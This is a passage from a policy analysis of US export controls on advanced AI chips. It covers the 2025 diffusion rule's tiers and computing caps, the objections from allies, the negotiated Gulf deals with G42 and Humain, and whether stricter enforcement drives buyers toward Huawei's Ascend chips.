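Southeast Asia's appeal also came partly from its neutrality, which let data centres there supply American computing power to Chinese customers, according to Wen (2026) in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test*. Stricter rules may reassure an American bank, but they make the region less useful to the Chinese customers who fill perhaps half of Malaysia's capacity. A hub with mostly American and local tenants has much more to gain from stricter rules than one built around ByteDance.

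Governments also need to believe that good conduct will bring relief. Malaysia introduced export permits in July 2025, and BIS still named it in the rule sixteen months later. BIS can reply that the permits covered only exports, so Malaysia still could not say who had the chips. But a government deciding whether to pay for an import register and regular inspections will want to know whether these would get it off the list. Zankore is an early test of the reputation argument. If BIS grants its licences and the banks then release the loan on terms no worse than those agreed in September, licensing will have done honest borrowers some good.

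## Friction with would-be AI hubs in Europe, India and the Gulf

The November 2026 rule singles out five countries. In January 2025, BIS had tried to license chips worldwide through the diffusion rule, and about 150 governments learned that Washington ranked them below its closest partners. Exporters never had to comply with the rule, but it is still the best evidence of how friendly countries react to worldwide controls. The Trump administration dropped it and negotiated separately with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia.

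### Three tiers

The diffusion rule required a licence to send advanced data-centre chips to any country, then set out who could avoid the requirement or expect approval. The regulatory text, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an entry in a database of AI regulation, treats countries in three ways, which lawyers came to call tiers:

- Tier 1 was the United States and 18 partners, among them Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies based there could receive chips without a licence once they had certified how they would use them. BIS trusted these countries because they had measures against diversion and their AI industries were unlikely to threaten US security, according to Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Department Imposes Sweeping Global Restrictions on AI Technologies* (2025).
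- Tier 2 was nearly everyone else, including Poland, Switzerland, Portugal, India, Israel and the Gulf states. BIS would normally approve licences until a country reached a cap on computing power, and then deny them. Earlier rules had left many of these countries open to smugglers, and the cap limited how much could leak through any one of them.
- Tier 3 was China, Macau and the other countries under a US arms embargo, for which BIS kept its presumption of denial. The presumption also covered companies with a parent there, so a Chinese company could not avoid it by buying through a subsidiary in Dubai.

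Some shipments to Tier 2 did not count towards the cap. A buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP of chips a year without a licence, though only directly from the exporter, because the exemption did not cover sales through distributors, as Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025) points out. Larger buyers could apply to become a "validated end user", and there were two kinds of approval:

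- Universal approval was for companies based in Tier 1. It let them build data centres anywhere outside Tier 3, provided that they kept at least 75 percent of their AI computing power in Tier 1 and put no more than 7 percent in any other single country. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States.
- National approval was open to companies from Tier 2 as well. It covered one country at a time and gave the company its own allocation there, separate from the country's cap.

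Approved companies had to report twice a year how many chips they had at each site, keep records for five years and let BIS inspect them. Applicants for national approval also had to list their customers and explain how they could show that the chips had not left the country. One suggested method was to time signals between the chips and secure servers nearby, since chips far away could not reply as quickly.

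The repeated counts addressed a known weakness of one-off inspections. In ChinaTalk's *AI Diffusion Export Controls*, a panel discussion recorded when the rule came out, the analyst Jimmy Goodrich described reports that a data centre's operators shipped the equipment out after Nvidia's only inspection.

Other parts of the rule had little to do with smuggling. The 50 percent limit kept large data centres in the United States, and BIS set the national allocations so that their holders would stay a generation behind the most advanced AI models. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a CSIS paper (Harithas 2025), describes the worry behind these limits, which is that AI companies go where power is cheap and governments offer incentives, and such places may not share American priorities. If the 7 percent limit had stopped Microsoft from expanding in the UAE, most of the loss would have come from keeping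 AI in the United States rather than from preventing diversion.

### How many chips the caps allowed

The cap for each Tier 2 country was 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the calculation is:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 49,899 chips

The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rounds this to 50,000. The same sum for Nvidia's newer GB300, which has a TPP of about 60,000 at the speeds Nvidia publishes, gives much smaller numbers:

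| Limit under the diffusion rule | TPP, million | H100s | GB300s |
|---|---|---|---|
| One buyer, per year, without a licence | 26.9 | 1,700 | 450 |
| One country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 | 50,000 | 13,200 |
| One country whose government gave security assurances | 1,580 | 100,000 | 26,300 |
| One nationally approved company, end of 2025 | 1,583 | 100,000 | 26,400 |
| One nationally approved company, 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 | 84,400 |

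Chips that a country had received before 2025 did not count toward its limit. Switzerland's Alps supercomputer, which has about 10,750 chips roughly as fast as the H100, was already running, so the Swiss could have added four more machines like it.

The diffusion rule was milder for small buyers than the rule that replaced it. The Johor company could have bought up to 1,700 H100s a year directly from an exporter without a licence, but since November 2026 it has needed a licence even for its first server. Under the diffusion rule, the 8,000-chip data centre in the earlier example would have required a licence and, if it used H100s, would have taken up 16 percent of Malaysia's cap.

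### Who objected

The BIS rule put 10 EU members in Tier 1 and the other 17 in Tier 2. The European Commission responded on the day of its release, with two commissioners saying the EU was "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". The split was awkward for a single market, because a company in Berlin could have bought chips freely while its subsidiary in Warsaw faced a different procedure.

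Polish ministers pressed for a change. Poland hosts thousands of American troops but ranked below neutral Ireland, which was in Tier 1. Swiss officials raised the matter with Washington. Portugal had a commercial reason to object, because the rule ranked it below Spain, a rival for data-centre projects, while developers were building a large campus at Sines. Israeli officials sought promotion to Tier 1. Nvidia employs thousands of engineers in Israel, some of whom design networking equipment for the systems the rule restricted.

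In India, industry representatives expected little effect on small and medium-sized projects but delays to data centres needing hundreds of thousands of chips. The government's AI programme had lined up about 18,700 chips by the end of January 2025, well below the cap. In February Donald Trump and Narendra Modi agreed that their countries would prepare a roadmap for AI infrastructure in India, which gave India a way to pursue the matter privately.

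Exports of the chips to these five countries had not needed a licence before. Exports to the UAE and Saudi Arabia had needed one since 2023, so for them the rule replaced case-by-case review with a presumption of approval up to a published limit. This helps explain why many of the loudest complaints came from countries that posed less risk.

American companies objected in stronger terms than most governments. Nvidia said the rule threatened innovation and economic growth worldwide and would not improve US security. Before BIS published the rule, an Oracle executive predicted it would be among the most destructive measures ever imposed on the American technology industry. The Semiconductor Industry Association complained that officials had rushed it out days before a change of president, without meaningful input from industry.

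Some of these complaints were better founded than others. The association was right about the timing. Nvidia also warned that the rule would control technology found in ordinary gaming computers, but Lennart Heim, then an analyst at the research organisation RAND, told ChinaTalk that in Tier 2 only data-centre chips were affected and that "any gamer in Saudi Arabia, UAE, India is fine". Oracle had a particular interest because, according to Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, ByteDance was one of its main cloud customers.

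In February 2025, Microsoft asked the new administration to relax the limits on Tier 2 countries, even though universal approval would have given the largest American cloud companies an advantage over local rivals. Microsoft said that customers in those countries had begun to worry about whether they could rely on American supply.

### The reply that most buyers would stay under the caps

When it announced the rule, the White House said that orders of up to about 1,700 advanced chips would need no licence, and that this covered "the overwhelming majority of chip orders", especially those from universities, hospitals and research organisations. It called this an improvement on the existing system. That was true for a hospital in Abu Dhabi, but a hospital in Warsaw already needed no licence.

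The White House was also counting orders, and a few large orders can contain most of the chips. Suppose 95 of 100 buyers order 200 chips each and the other five, such as governments planning national data centres, order 20,000 each. Then 95 percent of the orders would be exempt, but the five that aren't would contain 84 percent of the chips.

Large buyers still had other ways to get chips. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains that chips sent to approved companies would not count against the national cap, so Microsoft could have built in Poland without using any of Poland's 50,000-chip cap. Goodrich pointed out that America's fastest supercomputer for nuclear weapons work had 44,000 chips, so the cap alone would have allowed a machine of that size in any Tier 2 country.

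The EU's plan for AI "gigafactories", announced in February 2025, called for about 100,000 advanced chips at each site. Under the US AI Diffusion Rule, a site in Poland would therefore have needed company-level approval. With Nvidia's B200 chips, its total processing performance (TPP) would have been 3.6 billion, which the rule would have let an approved company reach by late 2026. With GB300s, it would have been 6 billion, more than the rule allowed even in 2027.

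Some planned projects might not have been worth much to their countries. Goodrich suggested that Thailand would gain more from spending $5 billion on using AI in banks, hospitals and transport than from spending it on its own data centres. A country can rent computing power from American companies for most purposes. On this view, a country that cancels a national project loses far less than the project's budget, and may even gain.

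Governments had a reasonable answer to the White House's reply. Heim acknowledged that a provider of remote computing can cut a customer off, which some governments hoped to avoid by owning the machines. Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, added that DeepSeek may owe some of its efficiency to years of running its own servers. The White House's reply therefore works well for a university but not for a government that wants independence, and it does not address the complaint about rank.

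### Why the rule was dropped, and what its short life shows

On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind and replace the rule. According to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, the official reasons were that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged diplomatic relations. The Commerce Department later called it "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous", though some ideas then rumoured for its replacement would have been even more burdensome, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*.

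The timing suggests a further motive, because Trump arrived in Saudi Arabia the same day to begin a Gulf tour on which he and his hosts announced AI projects far larger than the rule would have allowed. The administration has not said this was why it dropped the rule, and months of lobbying by chipmakers and allied governments may have been enough to persuade it.

Nobody can calculate the diffusion rule's cost from lost sales, because no country reached its cap and BIS refused nobody under the rule. Some buyers may have postponed orders between January and May to see what the new president would do, and others may have hurried to buy before the deadline. Sales figures for those months would mix the two effects. Goodrich advised watching what companies told their investors, since in the past some had called a control catastrophic in public and then told investors it would have no effect. When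 he spoke, he had seen no company warn its investors about the diffusion rule, but the rule was only days old.

The episode is better evidence about politics. A single BIS publication drew protests from several allies that had no part in smuggling, and they objected mostly to being ranked. A rule with higher caps but the same tiers would probably have met many of the same objections.

### The Gulf agreements

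Negotiating with one government at a time avoids a public ranking of countries. During Trump's visit in May 2025, the UAE presented plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which would be the largest outside the United States. Its first large part, Stargate UAE, is a one-gigawatt cluster developed by the Emirati company G42 with American partners including Nvidia. The two governments also reached a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips.

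The Commerce Department approved shipments in stages. Hancock (2026), in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE and Saudi*, reports that the department authorised up to 35,000 GB300s each for G42 and the Saudi state-backed company Humain on 19 November 2025, six months after the announcement. The approvals were conditional on security and reporting requirements. Earlier that day, Humain had said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, so the authorisation covered about 6 percent of its plan.

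The size of these approvals can be judged against the caps in the abandoned diffusion rule. At a total processing performance (TPP) of 60,000 each, 35,000 GB300s total 2.1 billion TPP, or 2.7 times the cap for an entire Tier 2 country. The rule would have allowed a nationally approved company 1.58 billion TPP at the end of 2025 and 2.69 billion from April 2026. If G42 had obtained national approval, it could therefore have received the same chips under the rule about five months later.

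The diffusion rule would not have allowed the full one-gigawatt project. In October 2026, Humain and Nvidia announced a programme for about 27,000 chips and up to 84 megawatts. At that ratio, one gigawatt would support about 320,000 chips. If those were GB300s, they would be almost four times what the rule allowed an approved company in 2027. American partners could have supplied some of the chips above that limit under their own approvals.

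On 10 July 2026 the United States went much further for the UAE, exempting the Emirati government, G42, its subsidiary Core42 and American companies such as Microsoft, Oracle and OpenAI from licence requirements for advanced chips there (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, Reuters). Commerce also promised to look favourably on applications for MGX, an Emirati investment company. Saudi Arabia received no such exemption, and the November 2026 rule restored the older licence requirements for the country groups it belongs to.

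This exemption lets G42 buy chips without limit on the condition that it becomes an American company within nine months, according to *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026), an article in the Italian newspaper Il Foglio. Critics fear that G42 could rent its computing power to Chinese customers. The November rule's control on data centres partly addresses this concern, since it would still apply to G42 under American ownership.

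As of late 2026, the published figures cover chips authorised and planned, not chips delivered. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) reported on 26 October that the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE were still due to start operating before the end of the year. Humain's programme was to begin in the last quarter of 2026, with large-scale deployment from mid-2027.

Licensing does not account for all of this time. At Humain's ratio of power to chips, the 35,000 chips authorised for G42 need about 110 megawatts, and the site's first 200 megawatts were not due until about a year after the approval. A licence delay costs money when a finished site has no chips to install, but here the site was probably not ready for them. The war with Iran could also have slowed construction, though Nvidia said in October that its plans in the region had not changed (Combs (2026),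 in *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*).

### A published formula or a negotiated deal

The diffusion rule was easier for buyers to plan around, at least in principle. A cloud company in Warsaw could look up Poland's cap for the next three years, and BIS promised to publish how much of each cap remained. But the rule lasted four months, and BIS had set no figures for the years after 2027, even though data centres are meant to run well beyond then.

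The Gulf agreements depend more on relations between leaders. Commerce justified the July exemption partly by the UAE's help in the war with Iran, and The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* presents the exemption as a reward. Operators cannot plan for such a criterion. Hancock reports that Gulf governments now worry that the upheaval at Nvidia could slow US approval of more chips, and some members of Congress want to add new chip controls to the annual defence bill.

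The formula would probably have been faster for small buyers, who needed no approval, and for large American cloud companies. BIS was to decide complete applications for universal approval within 30 days, though a company then had to give 180 days' notice before shipping to a new site. National approval could have taken much longer, because it might depend on an agreement between governments. Even with the president's personal support, the UAE waited six months for G42's first large authorisation and fourteen months for the exemption. A country without that support would probably wait longer, especially while BIS has a backlog.

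Neither approach treated allies equally. The tiers put Poland below Ireland, and identical country caps allowed one H100 for every 29,000 Indians and one for every 11 Maltese. The negotiated approach has produced a stranger order. The July change put the UAE in a group of NATO members and other allies that get easier access to sensitive exports. The UAE is the only member of the group outside the multilateral regimes through which governments coordinate export controls. Israel and Saudi Arabia are not in the group, and four months after the July change BIS imposed new licence requirements on Singapore.

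Universal approval would have favoured American companies, and the November rule also favours them by exempting them from its destination requirement. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an article for investors, calls this exemption a "five-country carve-out".

The diffusion rule, as written, had stronger safeguards against diversion. It required chip counts from every approved company, and those seeking national approval also had to provide customer lists and a way of checking location. These terms were public. But the rule was weak on remote access, since a Tier 2 operator with an ordinary licence could generally still rent its chips to Chinese companies. It is also doubtful that BIS had the staff to run such a system, a question Goodrich raised at the time.

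The security terms for G42 and Humain are harder to assess because the governments have not published them in full. An agreement for a few very large sites is easier to police than a formula for 150 countries, and both companies have a great deal to lose if chips go missing. But licence-free access removes a chance for officials to object. A former Commerce official told Freifeld that it would leave no room for debate inside the administration, where G42's licences had been contentious because of its potential Chinese customers. Senator Warren criticised the exemption, citing reported diversion concerns, and said that the Emirati royal behind G42 and MGX had secretly bought 49 percent of the Trump family's cryptocurrency company.

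### Protests and measurable consequences

Complaints from governments harm the United States only if they change what those governments or their companies do. A cancelled data centre would be the most direct evidence of harm, but the European and Indian objections were about what the caps might prevent in future. The caps never took effect, so a project that failed in early 2025 could as easily have failed for lack of power or customers. Buyers in Poland, Switzerland, Portugal, India and Israel now face roughly the same restrictions as before 2025, except that the November rule's control on data centres applies to any of them with enough Chinese customers.

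The EU did not visibly retaliate. In a joint statement with the United States in August 2025, it said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips. It also planned to adopt security requirements in line with American ones to keep the technology from leaking to "destinations of concern". That is closer cooperation on enforcement than before the rule, which suggests that the quarrel did little lasting harm. But the EU was negotiating over tariffs at the time, and the administration had dropped the rule three months earlier, so we can't tell from the statement how European governments would have behaved if BIS had enforced the caps for years.

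Reduced cooperation from local governments would do the most damage to the controls themselves, because American investigators need local officials to visit sites, open customs records and question companies. It would also be hard for outsiders to detect, because a resentful government can take longer to answer requests and neither side has much reason to publicize the delay.

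## Whether strict rules send buyers to Chinese suppliers

If Dell cannot ship to the Johor company, Huawei might offer to supply it instead. Huawei, a Chinese telecoms and electronics group, designs the Ascend AI chips, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. American chipmakers warn that strict rules will drive foreign customers to Huawei permanently. That loss belongs under S in the cost sum, and it would be harder to reverse than a late delivery.

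The warning depends on five claims, all of which have to hold:

1. Enforcement delays or refuses an order from a buyer who wanted American chips.
2. A Chinese supplier has chips to sell.
3. The chips are good enough for the buyer's work.
4. The buyer accepts the legal risk of using them.
5. The switch lasts, because the buyer's software and staff adapt to the new chips.

Since November, many buyers in Southeast Asia have faced delays or refusals. If one of the other claims is false, these buyers may still go without chips, but China does not gain lasting customers.

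### How Nvidia and AMD put it

On Nvidia's results call in May 2025, Huang argued that shielding Chinese chipmakers from American competition would strengthen them abroad. He said the AI race was about which "stack" the world ran on, meaning the chips and the software written for them. He has also argued that selling chips in China would keep the country dependent on American technology, according to The National's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to South-East Asia amid US crackdown* (2026). Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, told a Senate committee, also in May 2025, that if the rest of the world could not fully adopt American technology, other technologies would take its place, even if they were worse at first.

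Su's version is more relevant to enforcement, because it concerns countries where most buyers could get American chips until BIS or the sellers stopped them. Huang was talking mainly about China, where the export controls themselves keep out his best products. AMD and Nvidia would both profit from looser rules. They also know their customers better than outsiders do, but neither Su nor Huang named a buyer outside China in those remarks that had switched to a Chinese supplier.

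### How many chips Huawei can spare

Estimates of Huawei's output vary. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year, and that most or all of them would go to companies in China. ComSoc Techblog's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* cites Bloomberg's sources, who said Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output, which implies about 300,000 in 2025.

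The 910C has a TPP of about 12,500, so 600,000 of them would equal about 470,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought about that much computing power into China in 2025.

Huawei may not be able to sustain even that output. Part of its supply allegedly came from the Taiwanese foundry TSMC, which made more than 2 million chips for front companies acting for Huawei, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. If CSIS is counting dies, the pieces of silicon inside a finished chip, that would be enough for about a million 910Cs, which contain two each. Huawei will struggle to repeat that purchase now that foundries have to check their customers. Export controls have also cut it off from the latest memory chips made by SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, so it has begun to design its own.

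Chinese customers want more chips than Huawei can make. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), a Bloomberg report, says DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer 950DT chips in one data centre in Inner Mongolia. Huawei recently raised the price of that chip by 60 percent and told customers that components were scarce. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei acknowledged at its annual conference in September that supply could not keep up with demand.

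Other Chinese chip designers add little that a foreign buyer could use. *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift* (Hart, 2026) reports that one of them, Biren, had revenue of $183.9 million in the first half of 2026, almost 2,000 percent more than a year earlier. Nvidia's data-centre business took in that much about every four hours, on average, in its October quarter.

The November rule has made Chinese chips even scarcer. AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the three companies are moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese suppliers because the rule threatens the computing power they rent abroad. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips and may move up to half of that budget. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that a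 Huawei system with 384 chips cost about $8 million. At that price, 15 billion yuan would buy about 100,000 Huawei chips.

The same rule also restricts the supply of Chinese chips. TSMC has suspended some advanced orders from Chinese chip designers, and SMIC, China's leading foundry, has faced limits on expanding its output. For now, the rule that keeps the Johor company from getting American servers also leaves Huawei with fewer chips to offer it. That could change over several years if Tencent's money pays for new factories.

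A commercial supplier in Huawei's position would sell nearly everything at home. But Huawei is leading a Beijing-backed campaign to export Chinese AI technology, and it could set aside a few thousand chips for a foreign government whose order had political value. It would have less reason to reserve chips for the Johor company.

### What the buyer would get

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 of the 910C chips, and Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 links 72 Nvidia chips. The Huawei column uses 2025 estimates from the research firm SemiAnalysis, and the Nvidia column uses the company's published specifications and a typical power draw.

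| | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | Nvidia GB300 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 |
| 16-bit operations per second, quadrillion | 300 | 180 |
| Fast memory, terabytes | 49 | 21 |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | 1,229 | 576 |
| Power, kilowatts | 560 | 140 |
| Computing per kilowatt | 0.54 | 1.29 |

Huawei makes up for weaker chips by using more of them. Its system is faster overall than Nvidia's and has more memory, but it needs four times the power and does less than half as much work per kilowatt. The table understates Nvidia's speed for the many companies that now run trained models in a 4-bit format. Nvidia's system is about six times as fast in that format as the speed listed in the table, and the 910C has no equivalent format.

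The extra electricity cost alone would not deter many buyers. Nvidia machines matching the Huawei system's 16-bit speed would draw about 230 kilowatts, 330 less than the Huawei system. At 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, the difference is about $340,000 a year on a system that costs around $8 million. A shortage of grid capacity is a bigger obstacle. With a fixed power connection, the Johor company could fit only about 40 percent as much computing into its building with Huawei as with Nvidia.

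Huawei's newer chip, the 950DT, is still far behind Nvidia's Rubin. According to specifications Huawei announced in September 2025, the 950DT performs 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, a TPP of 8,000. That is lower than the 910C's, though the 950DT handles low-precision formats better. Rubin's TPP is about 140,000, more than 17 times the 950DT's. Huawei says each later generation will double the computing power of the one before, and it intends to sell the next one, the Ascend 960, in 2027. It also plans to link as many as 100,000 chips in one cluster, which it says can make up for slower individual chips.

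Whether Huawei's chips are good enough depends on the work. Hart estimates that the 910C runs language models at 60 to 70 percent of the speed of an H100. Many companies still rent H100s, so a bank in Kuala Lumpur that wants a chatbot for its staff could manage with Huawei's chips. The Straits Times reports that leading Chinese developers such as DeepSeek still train advanced models largely on Nvidia chips, then use more Chinese chips to run the finished models. These developers have strong political reasons to use Huawei's chips for everything, so their continued use of Nvidia's for training is good evidence that Huawei's fall short there.

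### The American warning against Ascend chips

A buyer who accepts Huawei's slower chips also takes on a legal risk. In May 2025 BIS published guidance that using certain Ascend chips, including the 910B and 910C, anywhere in the world might violate US export rules. It reasoned that Huawei had probably developed the chips with American software, or that factories had produced them with American equipment, without the necessary licence. US rules forbid people to buy, use or service an item if they know that making it broke the export rules. BIS had first announced that using the chips anywhere was a violation, but within days it changed this to a warning about risk.

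Stan (2026) points out in *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* that no government has yet openly defied the guidance. A private operator would risk more by doing so than a government would. If BIS acted against the Johor company, the company could lose access to all American technology, including servers without advanced chips. Its bank would probably object before BIS acted, since lenders in the region already ask borrowers to prove that they comply with American rules.

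The threat works best on companies that still hope to buy from Nvidia. A company that Nvidia has permanently refused has less to lose, so over-compliance by American sellers weakens a deterrent BIS relies on. But if the deterrent works, a refused buyer ends up with neither supplier's chips, and Huawei gains nothing. The buyer's loss is no smaller, and it counts under R or I in the cost sum, as a refused order or an abandoned project.

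### Offers and installed systems

In the best-known example, Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced on 19 May 2025 that the country would deploy 3,000 Huawei Ascend units by 2026 with a local company called Skyvast. Her office withdrew the remarks the next day without explanation, and the trade ministry described the plan as a private project. Huawei said it had not shipped Ascend chips to Malaysia, according to a Bloomberg story carried by Advisor Perspectives (2025). No one has shown that the chips arrived, though some people cite the announcement as proof that buyers are switching to Chinese suppliers.

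That summer Huawei approached possible buyers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand. Digital Watch's *Huawei challenges Nvidia in global AI chip market* reports that Huawei offered its older 910B chips in quantities in the low thousands and had closed no deals. Huawei also offered remote access to its CloudMatrix 384 systems because it had too few to export, according to CIOTech Outlook (2025).

In August 2026 Huawei made a larger effort in Egypt. *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026) describes an offer of 2,008 chips: 1,408 from the 950 series to train models, and 600 to run finished models, which could be either 950-series chips or 910Bs. Huawei proposed to build everything within 12 months. The sale would have been the first confirmed export of Ascend chips, which Huawei had been trying to sell abroad for more than a year.

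If all 2,008 chips in Huawei's bid were 950DTs, their total processing performance (TPP) would add up to about 16 million, about the same as 270 of Nvidia's GB300s, which would fit in four of Nvidia's racks.

The US State Department responded by trying to assemble a rival offer from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft. On 8 September Vodafone Business and two partners signed agreements for an Egyptian data centre that will use Nvidia technology. *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington* (Lee, 2026) describes a 200-megawatt project costing $1 billion, while *Vodafone, Cassava and Elsewedy sign $1bn deal for Egypt AI data centre* (Williams, 2026) gives an initial capacity of 20 megawatts. At the costs used earlier for the Johor data centre, $1 billion would equip about 25 megawatts, so that sum probably covers only the initial phase. This project, too, has only been announced, and nobody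 has reported any chips installed there.

Egypt chose American chips even though BIS requires a licence to send them there, so the licence requirement alone did not drive it to Huawei. But the State Department was courting Egypt and had strong reason to want the licence approved, while the Johor company has no such backing.

Malaysia may yet provide the first real sale. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that the government was leaning towards Huawei's Ascend 910C for a 2 billion ringgit ($494 million) project to keep national data under domestic control. Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project* reports that state-linked Telekom Malaysia manages the project. *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud* (Wang, 2026) notes that the number of chips was unclear and that the government had not announced a supplier.

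Huawei could probably fill an order for a single prestigious project like this one, even though it has too few chips to supply a whole region. Half the budget would buy around 30 CloudMatrix systems at about $8 million each. Together they would contain some 12,000 chips, or 2 percent of the 910Cs that Huawei planned to make in 2026.

| Prospective buyer | Chips on offer | Outcome by September 2026 |
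|---|---|---|
| Skyvast, Malaysia, May 2025 | 3,000 Ascend units | Huawei said in 2025 that it had shipped none |
| UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, July 2025 | Low thousands of 910Bs | No confirmed sale |
| Egypt, August 2026 | 2,008 Ascend chips | Egypt announced a project with Nvidia technology |
| Malaysian government, September 2026 | 910Cs, number unknown | No decision announced |

None of these cases can be a reaction to the November rule, which came later. The Malaysian government also had motives unrelated to delays at BIS. It wanted control of its data, and one person familiar with its discussions said it regarded the choice as purely commercial, according to Сизов (2026), in *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США*. The rule may now push Telekom Malaysia towards Huawei, however, because the company has no American parent and would need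 a licence to receive Nvidia chips. If it chooses Huawei after waiting months for that licence, the chipmakers will have their first good example of strict rules sending a buyer to a Chinese supplier.

### Whether a switch would last

Developers write most AI software for Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA, and Huawei has its own, called CANN. A company that has trained its engineers and tuned its programs for one platform would have to spend money retraining them and adapting the programs to switch to the other, so the chipmakers infer that a customer who leaves will not come back.

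So far this habit has mostly protected Nvidia. Chinese developers have kept training on its chips through four years of controls, and some have gone to considerable trouble to rent them in Malaysia. The same habit would make Huawei's chips harder for the Johor company to rent out, because tenants expect CUDA to work, so its revenue would suffer even if the hardware ran perfectly.

Switching chips is easier for customers who only run finished models, because common software for this already supports several makes of chip. A buyer who could easily move to Huawei could therefore also move back. The chipmakers' fear is most plausible for a government programme that trains its own staff on Ascend systems, writes its own software and then orders the next generation to match. A small cloud company that rents chips by the hour has less reason to stay with one supplier.

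Buyers in the Middle East do not yet seem strongly locked in to Chinese suppliers. Lee found dozens of agreements since 2018 between Chinese technology companies and partners in Saudi Arabia and the UAE, many for surveillance and smart cities. The largest with published terms was worth $206 million. Both countries still ordered American chips on a far larger scale.

### The F-35 comparison

CSIS argues that the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require exported AI chips to support location verification, might lead buyers to see such chips as instruments of American regulation and look elsewhere. It also worries about a broader loss of trust among allies. It points out that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland dropped or reconsidered purchases of the F-35, an American fighter jet, partly because of rising costs and partly because they did not want to depend on software under American control.

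The comparison shows that friendly governments can change what they buy when they dislike the terms. But while a country that gives up the F-35 can order a Eurofighter, a French Rafale or a Swedish Gripen, no European company sells an AI chip that could replace Nvidia's in a large data centre. The motives in the three cases were also mixed, and Switzerland's dispute in 2025 was largely about price. The EU still planned to keep buying American AI chips after the quarrel over the diffusion rule.

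Besides Chinese suppliers, CSIS thinks companies in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel could benefit, because buyers would see them as neutral. Nvidia would lose those sales, but that would harm American security much less than losing them to Huawei. A European designer would probably still use American design software and a foundry with American equipment, so BIS could often control its chips as well.

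### China's home market and everyone else's

Many of the figures cited for the argument come from the Chinese market. Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of that market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 percent to zero. A year later, Eric Xu of Huawei said Ascend chips outsold Nvidia's there, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Hart projects that Huawei will hold about 60 percent of the market by the end of 2026.

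Nvidia lost business in China because of US controls on sales there, and because the Chinese government discouraged companies from buying the chips the US still allowed. In July 2025, weeks after the Trump administration reversed its restriction on the H20, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip. Stricter checks on buyers in Malaysia did not cause this loss, and loosening them would restore Nvidia's share only through smuggling.

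Defenders of the controls add that China would have built its own chips anyway. Huawei announced its first Ascend chips in 2018, four years before the broad American controls, and the government was subsidising semiconductors even earlier. This argument is convincing about Beijing's intentions but weaker about demand, because the controls have sent Huawei customers. Tencent and ByteDance kept planning large Nvidia purchases as long as they could, and they are moving money to Chinese suppliers only now that Washington threatens their access.

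The shift in those budgets is the best evidence so far that the November rule itself helps Chinese suppliers. Business is moving from Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, mostly in Southeast Asia, to Huawei and others inside China. But the shift results from extending the controls to remote access, and the customers involved are the ones BIS meant to restrict, so it does not show that honest Malaysian buyers are switching.

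Buyers also do not shift all of their lost spending to Chinese suppliers. Three Reuters sources expect total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to slow, and Alibaba has told investors that it may lower its long-term target for data-centre capacity. The AI developer Z.AI has fallen behind schedule on its next main model, and its rival Moonshot has warned that losing overseas computing could stretch its major release cycles from six months to more than a year. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China". These setbacks suggest that Chinese chips are not an easy substitute.

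### What would show that the argument had come true

Nobody had confirmed a single completed export of Ascend chips by September 2026, so any sale will make headlines. The size of the sale will matter more. Suppose buyers outside the United States and China install computing power equal to 3 million H100s in a year. That is a round and probably cautious assumption, since ChinaTalk cited a world total of 20 million. Huawei would need these exports to win a given share:

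| Huawei's share of the market | H100-equivalents a year | 910Cs needed | Share of the 910Cs planned for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 3,000 | 3,800 | 0.6 percent |
| 1 percent | 30,000 | 38,000 | 6 percent |
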